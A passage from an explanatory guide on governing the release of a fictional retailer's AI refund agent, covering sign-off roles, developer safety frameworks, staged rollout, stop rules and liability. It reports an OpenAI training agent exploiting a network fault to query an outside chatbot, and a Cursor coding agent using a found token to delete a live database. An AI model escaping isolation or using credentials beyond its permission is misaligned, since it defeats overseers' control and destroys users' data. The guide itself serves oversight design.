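| US civilian information systems | A senior authorising official | A senior authorising official | The official cannot delegate the signature |
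| Canada's directive, as first issued | Nobody, beyond the usual managers | The deputy head, then a committee of ministers | The level depends on whether people can reverse the harm |

The retailer cannot use any of these scales unchanged. On the military scale, a $60 refund is a negligible loss however often it happens, and a frequent negligible loss is only a medium risk. The programme manager could therefore accept the risk of wrong refunds without anyone else's approval, even though they would cost $657,000 a year. A wrong refusal would probably fall into Canada's first or second level because an appeal can reverse it, but the refusal stands if the customer never appeals.

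The retailer's own rules could let the project manager accept a risk if it falls only on the retailer and the highest estimated cost is under $100,000 a year. Any larger risk, and any risk to customers, would go to the chief operating officer, who runs both customer service and payments. If an agent could permanently harm more than a thousand people, the board would decide.

### Who decides at four AI developers

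OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns these roles for the most severe risks, and OpenAI still used the framework to rate Astra in September 2026. The Safety Advisory Group, leaders from different parts of the company, reviews one report on what a model can do and another on the safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.

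The framework gives the group no power to "filibuster", so it cannot block a release, and leadership may decide without its participation. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms and may be reappointed. This could discourage members from objecting too often, although there is no public evidence that it has. The group does make the final decision on whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework, and a model outside the framework would skip this review.

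OpenAI's board can overrule the chief executive by reversing a decision or ordering a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticised OpenAI's corporate restructuring, reports that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that there were two times when "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, the committee asked for information or more data before its final review.

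This is fairly good evidence, because Kolter was testifying in court and a critic of the company is reporting it. But two delays do not show how the committee would respond if the chief executive resisted, and the word "requested" does not make clear whether the committee gave an order. Not For Private Gain describes the evidence as limited.

OpenAI makes its Irish subsidiary responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice, and the subsidiary's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. But OpenAI's governance framework refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of how the company decides on deployment, and that document doesn't mention the Irish board. It is therefore unclear whether the Irish directors could keep a model out of Europe after the chief executive had approved it.

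The other three developers also published their decision procedures in 2025, but they revise these policies often, and Anthropic has since rewritten its own. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decided whether a model met the conditions for release. Before going ahead, they had to send the decision and the evidence to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. The policy gave neither a formal veto over a particular model. It made the Responsible Scaling Officer answerable alongside the chief executive, but from 2024 that officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was hardly independent of the company's ambitions.

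Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) gave the release decision to committees. Once a model reached a critical capability level, the company could make it generally available only after an appropriate governance body had found the safety case adequate. The framework named three councils that might review the company's response to such a model but joined them with "and/or", so a reader cannot tell which council would have to approve a particular release or which person would answer for it. This comes closest to the problem of many hands, although Google may have clearer rules internally.

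Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, also from February 2025, gives the final decision to the executive officers who run its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. They receive the test results and a recommendation, which must show that the safeguards have reduced the risk to medium or low and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Allowing delegates is convenient for a large company, but the person who accepts the risk could then be much less senior than those officers. The US civilian rule against delegating the signature prevents this.

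| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a designee | The board |
| Anthropic, 2025 policy | Internal teams, with outside advice on important cases | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody named, though the board and the trust see the decision first |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | The teams that prepare the safety case | An "appropriate" governance body | Nobody named |
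| Microsoft, 2025 framework | The teams that assess the model and its safeguards | Executive officers or their delegates | Nobody named |

METR lists accountability, through internal and external oversight, among the common elements of developers' safety policies. These four policies all provide for internal review, but none gives an outside body the power to stop a release. OpenAI's policy is the clearest about who can overrule whom, and it openly states how little formal power its safety advisers have. The retailer should be equally explicit, but it can give its head of security a veto over one matter, because delaying a refund agent does not threaten the company's survival.

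### The GPT-4 test in India

Reviewers can't use their powers if nobody tells them about a release. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before either company released them. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine with some users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* in 2024 that Microsoft had run the test without waiting for the board's approval.

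Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, which was still unreleased. It later acknowledged that some results had come from an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. According to Keach Hagey (2025) in *The Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI's independent directors learned of the missing approval from an employee who stopped one of them in a corridor. The director had just left a six-hour board meeting where nobody had mentioned it.

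The companies may not have considered a small test a release, but users in India still received the model's answers. The test could also have given the reviewers a useful warning. In November 2022, a user complained on a Microsoft forum that a Bing chatbot calling itself Sidney was rude and misbehaving. Similar complaints appeared around the world after Bing's public launch the following February. The chatbot in the forum complaint may not have used GPT-4, but reviewers who knew about the test could have asked.

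A technical lock would prevent this more reliably than a policy. The retailer's payment software should reject every refund request from the agent until the head of payments, who is outside the engineering team, activates the agent's credentials. The head of payments would do so only after seeing the signed decision, and only for the customers it covers. An engineer who wanted to try the agent on fifty real customers over a weekend would then have to ask for approval first.

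### Singapore's allocation of duties

A good release decision depends on other people doing their jobs properly. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It recommends that organisations divide responsibilities among four internal groups and agree with outside suppliers who is responsible for what.

| Group | Main duties in the framework | At the retailer |
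|---|---|---|
| Key decision-makers | Set the agent's goals, limits and overall governance | The chief operating officer and the finance director |
| Product teams | Design, test, deploy and monitor the agent | The engineers, the test lead and the project manager |
| Cybersecurity teams | Set baseline protections and test the agent's security | The head of security and the security team |
| Users | Use the agent responsibly and follow the organisation's policies | Service staff who take over its conversations |

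The framework suits agents well because it addresses overlapping duties. For example, the retailer's engineers choose which tools the agent gets, but the security team decides how to protect them. If each team assumes the other has checked the link between the agent and the order records, neither will check it. The retailer can prevent this by naming one owner for each permission on the list.

The framework also covers model developers, tool providers and others outside the organisation whose products the agent depends on. The retailer's contract could require the supplier to give 30 days' notice before replacing the model, and to report any successful prompt injection that affects other customers. Without those terms, the chief operating officer would be accepting a risk that the supplier could change without telling her.

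Allocating duties to groups leaves part of the many-hands problem unsolved, because "the product team" cannot explain a decision to an angry customer. An organisation still has to name a person for each duty. In the users' row, service staff can reasonably be responsible for passing on complaints, but making them responsible for every mistake they fail to catch would turn them into Elish's crumple zone. The Singapore framework partly recognises this danger, warning that people tend to trust automated systems too much and recommending regular checks on whether human oversight works.

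### Dissent and the burden of proof

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, recommended against launching Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the boosters' segments. Hot gas had leaked past some of them on the coldest previous launch, when the seals were at about 53°F. The forecast was now much colder. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers left the conference call to discuss it privately. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, told Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund then supported the launch.

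Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the new recommendation, so a vice-president, Joseph Kilminster, signed it in Utah. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

Thiokol's engineers normally had to show that the boosters were safe to fly. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who objected, told the presidential commission on the Challenger accident that this time they had to prove beyond doubt that a launch was unsafe. They couldn't, partly because the discussion covered only the flights with damaged seals. The commission later looked at all the flights and found damage on three of the 20 launches at 66°F or above, and on all four of the colder ones. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been only about a 1 in 300 chance that the seven launches with damage included all four of the coldest.

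Because the burden of proof had been reversed, this gap in the analysis was treated as a reason to launch, when under the usual rule it would have been a reason to wait. The officials who gave final approval also did not know about the engineers' objections, because the managers on the call had not passed them on. The commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

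The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained the launch differently in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that managers had mostly followed NASA's rules and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Over several years, they had come to treat seal damage as normal because each flight with damaged seals had returned safely. If she is right, a conscientious decision-maker with full authority might still have approved the launch. A requirement to pass on objections would have helped anyway, because the engineers' concern would have reached people who had not spent years getting used to the damage.

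NASA now has a formal dissent procedure. A team member who disagrees with a decision can either support it anyway or file a formal dissent. The two sides then write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and present the matter to the next level of management. The dissent can go up to NASA's Administrator. The procedure takes time, so it works best for disagreements important enough to write down.

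AI developers have parts of such a procedure. At OpenAI, any employee can raise a concern about a possible violation of the *Preparedness Framework* or how the company applies it. Employees can also request a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. OpenAI promises to investigate reports of non-compliance, but the framework sets no deadline for an answer and has no provision for delaying a release when someone raises a concern. Anthropic's 2025 policy let staff report possible violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, with a separate route to the board for reports about that officer. Staff who take a concern outside their company have to rely on whistleblower law.

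The retailer needs only a short rule for objections. Anyone who worked on the agent or reviewed it can record an objection in their own words, and nobody else may edit it. The chief operating officer must answer in writing within five working days, and the agent cannot be released until they do. If the objector is still dissatisfied and the harm would be irreversible, the chief executive has another five days to uphold or reject the objection. The original objection stays in the file for the next review. This gives someone with a vague worry, like the testers who felt uneasy about OpenAI's GPT-4o update, time to look for evidence without letting them delay the release forever.

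The chair should also ask the meeting, "Has the team shown that the agent meets its limits?" This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to release the agent, so it stays offline if the answer is unclear. Asking "Does anyone object?" would shift the burden to everyone else and count silence as approval.

### The completed sign-off for the refund agent

Suppose the retailer has hidden everything in the order records except the item, the price and the delivery date. The team has repeated its tests on this final version with the same results. It has also run 400 more valid claims from fluent customers. The agent again wrongly refused 4%, so the upper end of the interval is now below the 6% limit. Staff will handle customers with limited English.

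The proposed release therefore covers customers fluent in English and refunds of up to $200. The retailer and the names below are fictional.

| Person | Role in the decision | Statement | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena Brandt, test lead | Attests | The tests ran on the version proposed for release, and the file includes every failure found | Signed |
| The outside tester | Attests | The report describes two weeks of attacks and every one that worked. It went to the engineers and the chief operating officer at the same time | Signed |
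| Ian Whitcombe, head of payments | Attests | The payment software enforces the $200 ceiling and rejects a second refund for the same item | Signed |
| Teresa Mota, finance director | Attests | I set the limit of $5,000 a day before testing began and have not changed it | Signed |
| Colin Strand, privacy adviser | Consulted | The agent can still reveal what a customer bought, which may be private | Objected. The chief operating officer answered in writing |
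| Joyce Amadi, head of customer service | Must concur | Staff can handle the transferred conversations and the appeals | Refused at first, then concurred |
| Farid Haddad, head of security | Holds a veto | The agent cannot open another customer's orders | Did not use the veto |
| Margaret Tully, chief operating officer | Decides | I have read the file and accept the risks listed in this approval | Approved |
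| The service supervisor on duty | May stop the agent after release | I have rehearsed the shutdown and can do it without asking anyone | Signed by every supervisor |

The risks that Tully accepts should be stated in numbers. She accepts up to 75 wrong refunds a day, including ten to dishonest customers, and about 45 to 91 wrong refusals a day. She also accepts a small chance that an attacker will learn what one customer bought. She does not accept the risk to customers with limited English, so the agent is not approved to decide their claims.

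Amadi's first refusal was useful. Hiding the records and transferring customers with limited English would take about 25 hours of staff time a day. If half of the customers whose claims the agent refused appealed, their appeals would take nine more hours, and reviewing fifty refusals a day would take another four. The total was about 38 hours, or almost five shifts, and the rota had only three to spare. Amadi agreed once the rota had five spare shifts. Tully could have overridden the refusal in writing, but she would have had to explain who would answer the appeals.

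Strand's objection did not stop the release, because a privacy adviser can speak for the people affected but has no veto. Tully replied that the agent needs to know the item to decide a claim, and that she would hide the names of health products and send claims about them to staff. After that change, Brandt's team had to retest the agent before Tully could sign.

Haddad's veto covers only access to other customers' orders. If he thought the agent was too slow or too expensive, he could object like anyone else but could not block its release. Tully can't overrule him on access, so if they disagreed, the engineers would have to change the agent until Haddad was satisfied.

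After the release, stopping the agent requires less authority than starting it. Stopping it unnecessarily for half an hour sends about 200 conversations to staff, while leaving a faulty agent running for that time could affect all of those customers. A supervisor who stops the agent in good faith should face no penalty if the agent was working properly. Only Tully can approve a restart, after reading what the supervisor saw.

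## Limits, stages and expiry dates in the approval

The written approval should set out exactly what Tully approved, because her signature alone doesn't show this. Six months later, an engineer may need to check whether the agent is allowed to offer vouchers, and a new supervisor may need to check whether 40 wrong refunds in a day is normal.

The sign-off row of the risk assessment template in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* is a reasonable model. An AI governance officer and the engineering owner sign it, a governance council joins them for the most serious matters, and they add the date and the "next review trigger". The trigger is useful because the signatories have to think about what would change their minds. But it need not be a date, so an approval could last indefinitely if the trigger never occurred. Other rows cover permissions, spending limits and the conditions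 for halting the agent, but none has a place for the exact version or for remaining objections. The retailer can put all of this on two pages above Tully's signature.

| Part of the approval | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Version | Agent 4.6, meaning the exact model, instructions, tools, settings and safeguards that Brandt's team tested |
| Permissions | Read the item, price and delivery date of the current customer's orders, write to that customer, refuse a claim, and refund up to $200 once per item |
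| Users and uses | Customers fluent in English. Staff decide claims about health products |
| Accepted risks and their owners | At full scale, up to 75 wrong refunds a day, meaning the 65 at the top of the tested range plus ten to dishonest customers (Whitcombe), up to 91 wrong refusals a day (Amadi), and a small chance that an attacker learns what one customer bought (Haddad) |
| Unresolved objections | Strand: purchases other than health products can be private too. Tully's answer is attached |
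| Conditions | The rota keeps five spare shifts, and every refusal has a link to a member of staff |
| Stop rules for the first trial | 33 wrong refunds, 68 wrong refusals, one refund above $200, or one disclosure of another customer's order |
| Expiry | Each trial stage ends after 14 days. The full approval ends after six months |
| Facts that void the approval | The agent gains access to addresses, the supplier replaces the model, attacks exceed 20 a day, or fewer than half of wrongly refused customers appeal |

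Someone has to keep each condition true, as Amadi does by scheduling the spare shifts. A stop rule halts the agent when a count reaches a set number. A voiding fact, such as new access to addresses, removes one of Tully's reasons for accepting a risk, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

### Enlarging the release in stages

A staged release requires a separate decision before each larger group gets access. This limits how many people a missed fault can hurt and provides evidence from real customers.

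| Stage | What the agent does | Conversations a day | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drafts replies that staff check and send | 500 | 14 days |
| 2 | Decides claims from fluent customers chosen at random | 500 | 14 days |
| 3 | The same | 2,000 | 14 days |
| 4 | Decides claims from all fluent customers | All of theirs | Until the approval expires |

Customers should be chosen at random because volunteers may be more patient or more honest than other customers. A good result at one stage doesn't prove that the next is safe. For example, an employee catches bad replies in stage 1 but not in stage 2.

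OpenAI's models similarly lose a safeguard as they leave research. OpenAI described its reviews in *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18, 2026. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release outside the company, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards.

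During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model. Staff then use it outside isolation, with access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model gets around restrictions and how easily people can monitor it, and replays records of past coding work. Before public release, it runs more safety tests and automated attacks, and brings in outside testers for its most capable models. It also re-examines the warnings that monitoring raised during staff use. Before starting stage 2, the retailer can do a similar check by reading every draft that staff corrected in stage 1.

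### A stop rule set before launch

Tully should set the stop rules before the first customer uses the agent, because once the trial is running, the team will be tempted to treat each failure as a special case.

Stage 2 covers 500 × 14 = 7,000 conversations, so at the measured rate of 0.3% the retailer should expect about 21 wrong refunds. It can't rely on complaints to count them, because few customers complain about being paid too much. Staff should instead decide every claim a second time. At roughly 100 claims a day and five minutes each, this takes about one shift a day.

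Suppose the trial stops at the 33rd wrong refund. If the expected number of wrong refunds is λ and the errors are independent, the chance of exactly *k* wrong refunds is close to e<sup>−λ</sup>λ<sup>k</sup>/*k*! (the Poisson distribution). The chance that the trial stops is the sum of these chances for 33 and every higher number.

| True rate of wrong refunds | Expected number in 7,000 conversations | Chance that the trial stops |
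|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 21 | 0.9% |
| 0.4% | 28 | 19% |
| 0.5% | 35 | 66% |
| 0.65% | 45.5 | 98% |

An agent that performs as well as it did in testing would cause a false alarm in about one trial in 100. Tully would almost always catch an agent at 0.65%, the top of the tested range. The threshold has to be well below the number expected at that rate, because if she set it at 46, she would catch such an agent only about half the time.

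These figures hold only if the reviewers notice every wrong refund. If they notice only 80%, the chance of catching a rate of 0.65% falls from 98% to about 74%. The retailer can measure the share they notice by planting known errors among the claims they review.

Supervisors can check the total every day without causing extra false alarms, because it never goes down. The trial would also end early if the agent were very bad. An agent with a 3% rate would make about 15 wrong refunds a day, and the trial would probably end on the third day. A daily limit would work much less well. If Tully stopped the trial whenever a single day had four or more wrong refunds, an agent with a true rate of 0.3% would have a 61% chance of triggering the rule within the 14 days.

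Wrong refusals need a separate count. Fluent customers will make about 1,260 valid claims during the trial, and at the measured error rate of 4% the agent will wrongly refuse about 50 of them. Stopping the trial at 68 wrong refusals also gives a false alarm about once in 100 trials, but if the true rate is 6%, the trial will reach that limit only about 83% of the time. A single refund above $200 or disclosure of another customer's order is enough to stop the trial, because the payment software and the access limits should make both impossible and either one would mean that a safeguard has failed.

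In their deployment checklist, Huo and colleagues recommend trying to recover from a failure before rolling an agent back, for example by asking it to reflect on its mistake and try again. That could help a customer whose claim is stuck, but the failure should still count towards the stop rule. Otherwise the agent could fail more and more often while the count stayed low.

A stop rule also depends on how fast someone can act. 日本時事新聞 reports that on September 20 an OpenAI agent in training exploited a network fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. At full scale, the refund agent would handle about 1,000 conversations in that time. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If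 the control itself fails, frontier models' research work also stops. The retailer could likewise have its payment software reject the agent's refunds whenever the monitoring system has sent no signal for five minutes.

### What the trial cannot detect

If the trial finds 21 wrong refunds, the expected range at full scale will narrow from 11–65 a day to 19–46 a day. The trial will provide very little information about rare, severe harms. Suppose the agent does something disastrous in one conversation in 100,000. At 10,000 conversations a day, this would happen about every ten days, but the 7,000-conversation trial has only a 7% chance of including at least one case. For a 95% chance, the retailer would need about 300,000 conversations, which would take 600 days at the trial's pace.

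Prompt injection is also hard to study this way. If the full service attracts 20 attacks a day, a trial one-twentieth of its size might attract 14 in two weeks. If 1% of attacks succeed, the chance of seeing even one success in the trial would be only 13%. Attackers may ignore a small trial, and dishonest customers need time to find out which false stories work and tell each other. A trial in October would also miss the unusual claims that follow Christmas.

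A small release can expose failures that nobody had written a test for, as OpenAI's monitored staff trial of its long-running model did. Those failures appeared during limited use, so they were probably not very rare. A small trial can miss rarer ones, so even after a clean trial, Tully should leave the estimate for severe harms almost unchanged and keep relying on limits, such as hiding addresses, that work even against a failure nobody has seen.

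### Which changes reopen the review

The approval covers one version of the agent, but the retailer will want to change it. A US programme called FedRAMP, which certifies cloud services for federal agencies, has a detailed system for sorting changes. FedRAMP follows NIST in calling a change significant if it is likely to have a substantive effect on a system's security or privacy. Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), the cloud provider classifies each change and keeps a record of its reasoning:

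- Routine maintenance, such as ordinary patches, needs no notice.
- An "adaptive" change modifies the service without significant new security risks. The provider tells its customers within 10 business days after finishing.
- A "transformative" change alters the service's risk profile. The provider gives notice at least 30 business days before starting and sends final plans at least 10 business days before.
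- A change to the service's certification class requires a new assessment.

Each notice names the person who approved the change, and the retailer's notices should do the same. But a test based only on security and privacy is too narrow for an agent, because a new sentence in its instructions could double the number of wrong refusals without affecting either. FedRAMP also lists adding a model to an approved AI service as an example of an adaptive change, provided that no federal customer data reaches a new service. That would be too lenient for the refund agent, because replacing its model makes every failure rate in the register out of date.

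| Change | Example | What the retailer has to repeat | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of instructions | Asking the agent to write shorter replies | The standard tests, on the new version | Brandt |
| A new tool | Reading customers' photographs | The risk list, the security tests and the tests of refusals, then stage 2. A photograph can contain hidden instructions | Tully, unless Haddad uses his veto |
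| A wider permission | Raising the ceiling from $200 to $500 | The case for needing the power, the estimated losses and the tests at the new ceiling, then stage 2 | Tully |
| A new underlying model | The supplier's next version | Every test of behaviour, with new attacks, then stage 2. Limits in the payment software still hold | Tully |
| A new group of users | Customers with limited English | Consultation, the ethical review and separate tests for that group, then stage 2 | Tully |

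The team has to classify a change by its effect, not by which file the engineer edits. The instruction "Offer upset customers a $20 voucher" gives the agent a new power to spend money, even though it looks like a change of wording. An engineer in a hurry has a reason to choose the lightest class, so someone outside the engineering team should check the classification.

An agent can also change without anyone editing it. Huo and colleagues recommend storing lessons from past runs in an agent's memory, instructions or tools. They acknowledge that these lessons can be wrong and that it is unclear who would audit the changes. The retailer should turn off automatic learning and treat each batch of lessons as a new version.

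The approval rules need an exception for emergencies. FedRAMP lets providers make even transformative changes during an incident without advance notice, as long as they notify everyone and complete the assessment afterwards. The retailer could let any supervisor remove a power from the agent immediately, but require the normal review before anyone restores it.

### When updates come every week

The obvious objection is that nobody can fully review an agent after every change. If the team edits the instructions twice a week and each full review takes two weeks, a year of edits would need about 200 weeks of review. The team would either leave known faults in place or stop reporting its changes.

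FedRAMP's experience supports the objection. *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) describes the old requirement to ask permission for significant changes as one of the largest incentives to build separate government versions of cloud services. In February 2026 FedRAMP began widely releasing an optional process in which providers notify the government instead of asking permission. The notification rules become mandatory for existing providers in 2027, after a grace period. FedRAMP's announcement gives no figures on how many harmful changes the permission process stopped, so it is good evidence that full review is burdensome, but not that notification is equally safe.

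A lighter check is reasonable for small changes, but the retailer should cut meetings before it cuts tests. It can run 2,000 test conversations automatically overnight and have staff read only the apparent failures and a sample of the rest. If there are 12 or more wrong refunds, the change goes to full review. If the true rate of wrong refunds is 0.3%, chance alone will trigger a full review about 2% of the time, or twice a year at 100 edits a year. If the true rate is 0.65%, the check will catch the problem about 65% of the time. A check with only 500 conversations and a threshold of five has a similar false alarm rate but would catch the problem only 23% of the time.

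Small changes can also add up. If each of 20 edits made wrong refunds 5% more common, the rate would rise from 0.3% to about 0.8%, although no single edit would look harmful. The team should therefore keep the threshold of 12 fixed instead of comparing each version with the one before. By the 20th edit, a single overnight check would have about an 87% chance of catching the increase. A full review after every 20 edits would also help protect against harms that the standard tests don't measure.

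### Review dates and expiry dates

OpenAI uses light checks, but certain events require a fuller assessment. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risks have materially changed. The results help it decide whether it needs more safeguards or an updated model report, which records its assessment of a model's most serious risks.

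For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will complete a new risk assessment and update the report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. Its examples are further training that materially changes what the model can do, new uses or connections to OpenAI's systems that materially increase the risk, and a serious incident.

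OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary in any of these cases:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice.

The first exception is too broad for an agent, because the risk can grow while the model stays the same, for example when attackers find a new method. OpenAI's other triggers may cover such a case, but only if someone notices it. The second exception avoids duplicate work, but customers may keep using the older model after the new one arrives. A six-monthly check only sets a review date, so the model can stay in service if the check is late.

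An expiry date ends the permission unless someone renews it. NIST's SP 800-37 allows authorisations for government systems to have a termination date, which an organisation can drop if its continuous monitoring is good enough. The refund agent's monitoring is new, so its approval should have an expiry date. Whitcombe can enforce the date by setting the agent's payment credentials to expire on the same day. The agent would then go back to drafting refund decisions for staff, which takes less than two shifts a day.

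The retailer should avoid setting an expiry date in its busiest season and should start the renewal six weeks before the approval expires. If the review runs late, Tully can extend the approval once, for 14 days, with a written reason and the same stop rules. Any further extension should go to the chief executive, because by then the full review would be more than six months old.

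## Legal responsibility for a released agent

Tully's approval binds only people inside the retailer, so a customer whom the agent harms can still ask a court to decide who pays. The best-known case began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares just after his grandmother died. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy, on another page, excluded claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

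In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its representatives, "including a chatbot". British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

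A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself badly. It gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot and no copy of the contract terms it relied on. But in 2026 two German courts heard fuller arguments and also held the companies responsible.

### Court decisions of 2026

On May 12, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company. Its chatbot had falsely said that the company's two managing directors, both doctors, were specialists in plastic surgery. According to the judgment, published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued, Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously. The judges replied that the company had chosen to use the chatbot and could control it. After the complaint, Aesthetify had stopped the false answers with one new instruction and a keyword filter.

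Aesthetify also said that a contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on accurate material. The court held the company responsible for its contractor. It also rejected the argument that customers know to check a chatbot's answers, reasoning that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's.

The court said that Aesthetify should have prevented the error before it first switched the chatbot on, because patients were bound to ask about qualifications and the error was easy to fix. This is the most useful part of the judgment for a release review. The court did not decide whether a company is also liable for answers that a user provokes with leading questions. Prompt injection raises a similar question. The judges gave permission to appeal, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the case as not final in June.

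Two weeks later, a regional court in Munich issued an interim order against Google, whose AI search summaries had linked a publisher to scams run by unrelated companies. LG München I (2026) treated the summaries as Google's own content, so Google couldn't rely on the protection EU law gives to companies that only host or find other people's material.

In June 2026, DLA Piper wrote in *The emerging common law of chatbots* that it knew of no similar US decision. California's AB 316, passed in 2025, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or shares the fault with somebody else.

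The first important US appeal decision on an agent came in August 2026. Perplexity's agent shopped on Amazon through its customers' own accounts, and Amazon sued Perplexity under anti-hacking laws. The Ninth Circuit found that the customer, not Perplexity, had probably "accessed" Amazon's computers, and it lifted an order blocking the agent. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the result depended on how the agent worked. The agent sent screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity, which sent back instructions, so Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The ruling leaves open claims for breach of contract or negligence, and the result could differ for a more autonomous agent.

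The retailer could not use this decision to blame its customers, because its own systems open the records and pay the refunds that customers request.

### Model developer, agent developer, deployer and user

A court can hold more than one of these parties liable for the same harm. It looks at what each controlled, promised and could have prevented.

| Party | Typical ground for a claim | For the refund agent |
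|---|---|---|
| Model developer | A defective model, or silence about a fault it knew of | The outside supplier |
| Agent developer | Unsafe tools, permissions or instructions | The retailer |
| Deployer | Breach of a duty to its own customers, or a false statement in its name | The retailer |
| User | Deliberate misuse, or an act the user told the agent to carry out | A customer or an attacker |

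An accident in April 2026 involved every party in the table except a malicious user. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a coding agent from Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem while working for PocketOS, a small software company. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held PocketOS's live database. A claim against Anthropic would have to concern the model's judgement, while a claim against Cursor would have to concern the lack of a confirmation step. Either company could reply that PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could find it.

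Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* describes responsibility for agents as unsettled in the United States, but says courts are unlikely to hold the agents themselves liable, since software cannot pay damages or appear in court. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat an agent like a human representative of whoever deploys it. This would give customers a clear defendant, but it would be too simple if it let a supplier escape responsibility for a fault that no deployer could have found.

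One US court has already allowed claims against a deployer's supplier. Workday sells software that screens job applicants, and a rejected applicant, Derek Mobley, sued it for discrimination. According to AI Standard of Care's *Agentic AI Liability*, Judge Rita Lin let the claims proceed because employers had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting candidates to Workday. She did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

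Most claims for damages in these cases depend on negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether that is adequate for agents, since reasonable care may not remove the risk to third parties. The problem is greatest for residual risk. If the retailer takes every reasonable precaution and the agent still leaks a customer's order, a pure negligence rule leaves the customer with the loss. Strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, would make the retailer pay.

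DLA Piper thinks courts in effect already hold companies strictly liable for the chatbots on their own websites. *Moffatt* gives this view some support, because the tribunal found a lack of care without examining how the airline had built or tested its chatbot. With thorough test records, the airline might have forced the tribunal to look more closely.

### What a signature changes

Tully signs as an employee. In most legal systems an employer is liable for what its staff do in the course of their work, so a customer can still sue the retailer. The signature doesn't normally make Tully liable for the company's debts. An internal form also cannot remove the retailer's duties to a customer who never agreed to it.

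The signed approval does become evidence. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

The retailer's register contains all three quantities. Hiding most of the order record costs about $76,000 a year and, at the highest estimate, prevents $146,000 of harm. Because Tully hid the records, the page with these figures helps the retailer. If she had read it and left the records open, a claimant's lawyer could have shown it to a jury.

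*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981) shows how badly such evidence can hurt a defendant. Richard Grimshaw was severely burned as a boy when a Ford Pinto was hit from behind and caught fire. There was evidence that Ford's managers knew from crash tests that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and that they could have protected it cheaply. A California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge had reduced from the jury's $125 million.

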